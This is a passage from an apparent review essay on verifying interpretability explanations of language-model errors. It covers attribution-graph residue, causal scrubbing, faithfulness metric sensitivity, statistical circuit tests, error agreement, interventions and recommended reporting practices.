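A study can also leave whole failures untraced. These dropped cases are a second kind of residue, and one that no score for an individual graph can reveal. Tan and colleagues are unusually open about theirs, and list why most of their failures gave no usable pair of wrong and right tokens:

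| Share of failures | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 12% |
| No identifiable wrong token | 0% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 5% |
| No right token to compare with | 67.3% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 68% |
| Wrong token's lead too small | 1.9% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Usable | 20.8% | 40.7% | 19.6% | 17.0% |

The columns do not add up to exactly 100%, so the reasons and the usable shares may come from slightly different counts. The number of failures analysed is also uncertain, because the percentages imply about 145 usable failures in the first three categories, while an appendix gives the total as 57.

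Most dropped failures had no right token to compare with the wrong one, because a right token had to lead to a correct answer when substituted. The usable failures are therefore ones that a single different token would have fixed. The dropped ones probably include many in which the model lacked the necessary ability or the mistake was spread over several steps. These are likely to be harder to explain, so the success rate among usable failures probably overstates the rate for failures in general. Even if Tan and colleagues had fully explained every usable agent failure, 83% of the agent failures would remain unexplained.

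A looser rule for choosing the comparison token might keep some of the dropped cases. Tan and colleagues tried three other comparison tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average about 7.5 of the ten prompt tokens that most favoured the wrong output stayed the same. But these 12 failures already had a suitable right token, so the test does not show how stable the results would be for failures without one.

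The other studies exclude cases for different reasons. *CodeCircuit* skips long prompts to limit the computing resources that tracing uses, but does not report how many. The Meta researchers kept a logic or arithmetic step only if a language model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct, and they note that this probably removed more faulty steps than correct ones. Graphs might have been most useful for the ambiguous mistakes they excluded.

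The best available figure for detailed case studies comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one that produced the made-up Karpathy citation. The figure covers prompts in general, so the share for wrong answers could be higher or lower. The researchers also counted a graph as a success if they learned something from it, which is a weaker standard than finding the cause of a mistake.

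## How much an explanation must capture to count as verified

Learning something from a graph is a low standard for success, and researchers disagree about what a higher one should be. Some measure how much of the model's performance an explanation recovers. Others run statistical tests, check whether the explanation reproduces the model's exact wrong answer, or intervene on the original model. The standard can also depend on the claim, since showing that a mechanism contributed to a failure takes less evidence than showing that nothing else did.

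### Recovering a share of performance

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues, describes a strict way to measure how much performance an explanation recovers. The researchers first state which parts of the model matter and what property of the input each part computes. They then swap activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap makes no difference. For example, if a part only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for a 5 can replace its activation for an 8. If a part plays no role, its activation can come from any input. The researchers make all these swaps at once and calculate

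share recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(swapped)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

Here L(model) is the model's normal loss, the quantity that training minimises. L(swapped) is its loss after the swaps, and L(shuffled) is its loss when the researchers randomly reassign the correct answers among the inputs.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, but their combination recovered only 72%. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, a simple explanation recovered 35%, and a version that let information flow along more routes recovered 86%.

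A fixed pass mark would reward vague explanations. If the mark were 80%, both partial explanations of the bracket model would pass and the fuller one would fail. An explanation that treats the whole model as a single part permits no swaps that matter, so it would score 100%. Redwood Research sets no pass mark, and its researchers call their own practice inconsistent because they allow only swaps that the explanation fully permits but still accept explanations that lose some performance.

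Some researchers choose a circuit's size by setting a minimum faithfulness score. For two of their automated methods, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on a separate set of prompts under resample ablation. Under the same ablation, the resulting IOI circuits reproduced 51.4% (EAP-IG) and 17.6% (Edge Pruning) of GPT-2 small's wrong answers. Other published circuits score far below 0.85. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in a Gemma model, and lowering the threshold for including features moved scores towards 1 only slowly and unevenly.

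The main objection to coverage thresholds is that the score depends heavily on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They also retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The variant closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges separately at each token position, had a median score well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of methods produced scores below zero.

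A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose that on two prompts the right answer leads by 4.0 and 0.5 logits in the model, and by 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25 = 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

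Scores for individual prompts varied widely too, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Near ties can produce such values. If the right answer leads by 0.01 in the model and by 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%. The percentage is just as hard to interpret when the model is wrong. If the right answer trails by 0.2 in the model and by 0.6 in the circuit, the score is 300%, although both give the same wrong answer.

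Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method is part of the question, not that the scores are useless. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Both circuits are right, each for a different question. For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between names.

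Redwood Research prefers resampling because it keeps a component's activations within their normal range while breaking their link to the current input. Researchers who use resampling would still have to decide which inputs to resample from and which components to ablate. The share of a model's behavior that an explanation recovers is therefore hard to compare with a threshold unless both are based on the same test method.

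An explanation can also score well on coverage while omitting causes. Redwood Research acknowledges that its test may accept an incomplete explanation, such as one that ignores the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. These heads lower the correct name's logit, so leaving them out can improve performance and offset the harm from omitting something useful. In principle, an explanation can include an imperfect rule that predicts wrong answers on certain inputs. But if the swapped model answers some of these inputs correctly, its loss falls and the score rises, even though the explanation has missed the failures. To expose such omissions, the researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most.

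Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later became much more sceptical. In a review, Shlegeris still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Shlegeris recommended judging interpretability methods by their results on practical tasks instead. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models had held up well under causal scrubbing. The exchange suggests that explanations of very small models can meet a high threshold, but that the same threshold might rule out almost every explanation of a large model.

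### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses separate tests instead of one score. They check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, contains everything relevant to the task and has no unnecessary parts.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the model on each prompt and counts how often the circuit scores higher. If they perform alike, this should happen about half the time, and the study allowed a deviation of ten percentage points either way. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from them. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not reliably change the score more than removing one of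 these random edges.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. The two from tiny models compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for induction passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI circuit passed none, and neither did the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a date range with a later year. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the date-range circuit's edges without making either circuit less faithful. But both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they clearly captured something real about how the model does these tasks.

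Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal, which can also happen when they use too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real departure. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of differences. A circuit whose scores were 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass.

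Rare failures hardly affect the equivalence test. GPT-2 small answers about 0.9% of IOI prompts wrongly, so a circuit that corrected all of these mistakes would change the count by less than one percentage point, well within the ten-point tolerance. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the tests only on the model's failures. The comparison with random circuits is also useful for failures, because it shows how often an arbitrary set of components would do as well.

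### Reproducing the exact wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test and set no minimum percentage for it. They also suggest measuring how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 100 multiple-choice questions, and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 45, a different wrong answer on 25 and the right answer on 30. Its error agreement is 45%, but it is wrong on 70% of the questions. On the 30 questions it gets right, the circuit lacks something that drove the model to a mistake. On the 25 where it gives a different wrong answer, it lacks whatever led the model to its particular choice. The two measures are the same when there are only two possible answers.

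This standard is arguably too strict for a circuit that researchers present only as an explanation of a model's successes. Many failures are close decisions, and a useful account of how the model performs a task need not include every small influence that can tip them. The standard still applies if researchers use the circuit to diagnose a failure.

A more practical difficulty is that this standard requires many failures. Zhang and colleagues left out two benchmark tasks because the models had failed on only seven and five test prompts. If a circuit reproduced five of seven failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true error agreement would be about 29% to 96%. For the repaired IOI circuit, which reproduced 75.1% of 225 failures, the interval is about 69% to 81%. A researcher who has traced one natural failure must therefore find many similar ones to apply the standard, and similar wrong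 answers may have different causes.

### Intervening on the original model

Interventions can test the proposed route to an answer as well as the answer itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) regard interventions as the best available standard. Their example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the team replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

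This result is convincing because the prediction was specific, could easily have failed, and was tested on the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared. A repair that changes "a" to "an" is weaker evidence, because only two outcomes are likely and many unrelated disturbances could reverse a close decision.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. One copy of a language model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstructions account for about 60% to 80% of the variance. But a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about its role. Suppose the first copy writes that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that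 the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the share of variance accounted for.

In an attribution graph, a transcoder with a small reconstruction loss reproduces most of what the MLP layers output, but the researcher's labels for its features can still be wrong. A small residue is therefore not enough to verify an explanation, though a large one is a reason to doubt it.

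Interventions have their own limitations. Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a lot of human effort, on top of the computing power needed to train the transcoder, so researchers can check very few of a widely used model's outputs. Because the features belong to the transcoder, the test also reduces dependence on the replacement model without removing it. A successful repair cannot rule out other causes. But an intervention can refute an explanation whose predictions fail, and Šekrst and Geld consider this possibility essential to any real check.

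Šekrst and Geld propose a graded standard of verification for natural language autoencoders. An explanation is better verified the more of its predictions about interventions come true. They also propose a higher standard when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. Researchers doing exploratory work could use an untested description if they marked it as a hypothesis, but in a safety audit, a description should pass an intervention test before anyone adds it to the record. These rules would suit attribution graphs equally well.

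### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that certain mechanisms operate in particular contexts but not how common they are or whether anything else is involved. They also warn that when these methods find no problem, that is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Good evidence that a traced mechanism took part still holds when there is unexplained residue, but the residue can easily hide a second mechanism.

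How much of the computation researchers need to trace therefore depends on what they claim. The requirements below are inferences from how the graphs and interventions work:

| Claim about a traced mechanism | Evidence needed | What could remain untraced |
|---|---|---|
| It contributed to the wrong answer | removing it reduces the wrong token's lead more than control interventions do | other causes of any size |
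| The model would have been right without it | removing it alone produces the right answer | other causes that were equally necessary |
| It was enough to produce the wrong answer | the wrong token stays ahead when researchers remove or replace everything outside the mechanism | causes that only increased the lead |
| It was the main cause | removing it corrects the answer, and no untraced contribution is comparably large | smaller contributions |
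| Nothing else contributed | the graph accounts for every influence, including those on attention | nothing |

Current graphs can often support the first claim and sometimes the second. Graphs that contain error nodes and hold attention patterns fixed cannot support the last.

Philosophers of science also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts, Carl Craver argued that a classic model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. Critics such as Batterman, Rice, Levy, Chirimuuta and Ross reply that leaving out details can improve an explanation, or at least not weaken it.

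Craver and Kaplan responded in "Are More Details Better?" (2020). According to Kohár and Krickel's *Compare and Contrast* (2020), Craver and Kaplan hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another. Kohár and Krickel accept much of this but think the account needs changes, partly because it leaves unclear how to decide what is relevant to a given contrast. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (2023), Krickel, de Bruin and Douw apply the revised account to Alzheimer's disease. They argue that researchers can explain patients' cognitive decline by highly connected brain regions losing their central place in the network. Researchers would not need to replace this description with finer detail about the mechanism to complete the explanation.

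The logit difference is a contrast of this kind. A graph that explains why a model wrote "a" instead of "an" is no less complete if it omits influences that raised both logits equally.

Michael Strevens's account of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, gives a more direct test of relevance. Strevens removes every detail that isn't necessary for the outcome to follow. An explanation of why a window broke, for instance, can leave out the exact shape of the fragments. By analogy, if the wrong token would have won without the residue, the residue affected only the size of its lead. If the right token would have won without it, the residue belongs in the explanation even though nobody can interpret it.

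Strevens also allows scientists to treat part of a system as a black box and take its behaviour for granted. An error node might qualify if its contribution is the same on failing prompts and on similar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the contribution differs, the node may contain what the researcher is trying to explain. Attribution graphs differ here from most of the examples in the philosophical dispute. A biologist usually knows what an omitted molecular detail is and can judge whether it matters, but a researcher knows only an error node's size and direction, and so has to measure its effect to judge whether it is relevant.

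If the standard depends on the claim, researchers can meet it by claiming less. For example, they could verify that one node contributed to a wrong answer, but this would be of little use if thousands of nodes each contributed slightly, as may be the case. The explanation's intended use therefore has to set a minimum. Repairing a model requires knowing that changing the mechanism corrects the answer without causing other failures, while ruling out a hidden cause requires a far more complete account.

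### No agreed threshold

Researchers do not seem to have agreed on a threshold for any of these standards. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, found little unity in interpretability research and reported that most studies use ad hoc evaluations. Individual teams choose their own cut-offs, such as 0.85.

The IOI circuit shows why it would be hard to choose a single threshold. The circuit scores well on faithfulness under mean ablation, but it fails the strict statistical tests and misses most of the model's wrong answers. Whether it counts as verified depends on what a researcher wants to use it for.

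### What to report about one failure

Without a common threshold, researchers can at least publish enough information for readers to apply their own. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers, across several circuit sizes. They also ask for the number of prompts in each group, the data split and the ablation rule. Researchers should sort the prompts by whether the full model was right and use the same groups for every circuit. They should also choose the circuit sizes before the final test so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

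These recommendations concern circuits. The other items in the table are inferences from the weaknesses of attribution graphs and are not an established standard:

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | its strength, and which right token the researchers compared with the wrong one | inference |
| Residue | the wrong token's lead in logits, with separate totals for error nodes that favoured and opposed it | inference |
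| Pruning | node and edge thresholds, and the signed contributions of what they removed | inference |
| Fidelity on failing prompts | how often the replacement model gives the same wrong answer without the reconstruction loss added back | inference |
| Agreement on held-out prompts | correct and error agreement, their difference, circuit sizes, number of prompts, data split and ablation rule | Zhang and colleagues |
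| Interventions | every strength tried, including zero, what stayed frozen, and the effects of control interventions | inference |
| Dropped cases | how many failures the researchers excluded, and why | inference |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "a" instead of "an" before "accountant", and that "a" leads "an" by 1.0 logit. The readable part of the graph contributes +0.3 to this lead. Error nodes contribute +0.9 and −0.3, and pruned nodes contribute +0.3 and −0.2, so the untraced part adds a net 0.7. Without it, "a" would still lead by 0.3 if everything else stayed the same. But the untraced contributions in favour of "a" add up to 1.2, which is more than the lead, so they could have decided the answer.

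The researchers then set a group of job-title features to zero. This reduces the lead from 1.0 to 0.4, while removing equally active control features reduces it by at most 0.1. The job-title features evidently contributed to the lead, but the model still gives the wrong answer without them.

The researchers test whether the explanation applies more widely by running the graph's features as a circuit on 40 other failures and on 40 correct answers that the model favored by equally small margins. The circuit writes "a" on 22 of the failures. This error agreement of 55% is close to what guessing between two articles would give. But the circuit writes "a" on only 10 of the prompts the model got right, so it does carry some information about which prompts fail.

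The researchers started with 90 failures. They traced one, kept 40 for the test and excluded the other 49 because the model's continuation made it unclear which article was right. The 55% therefore applies only to the clearer cases. To claim more than that the job-title features contributed, the researchers could replace the error nodes that favoured "a" with those from a closely matched prompt on which the model wrote "an".
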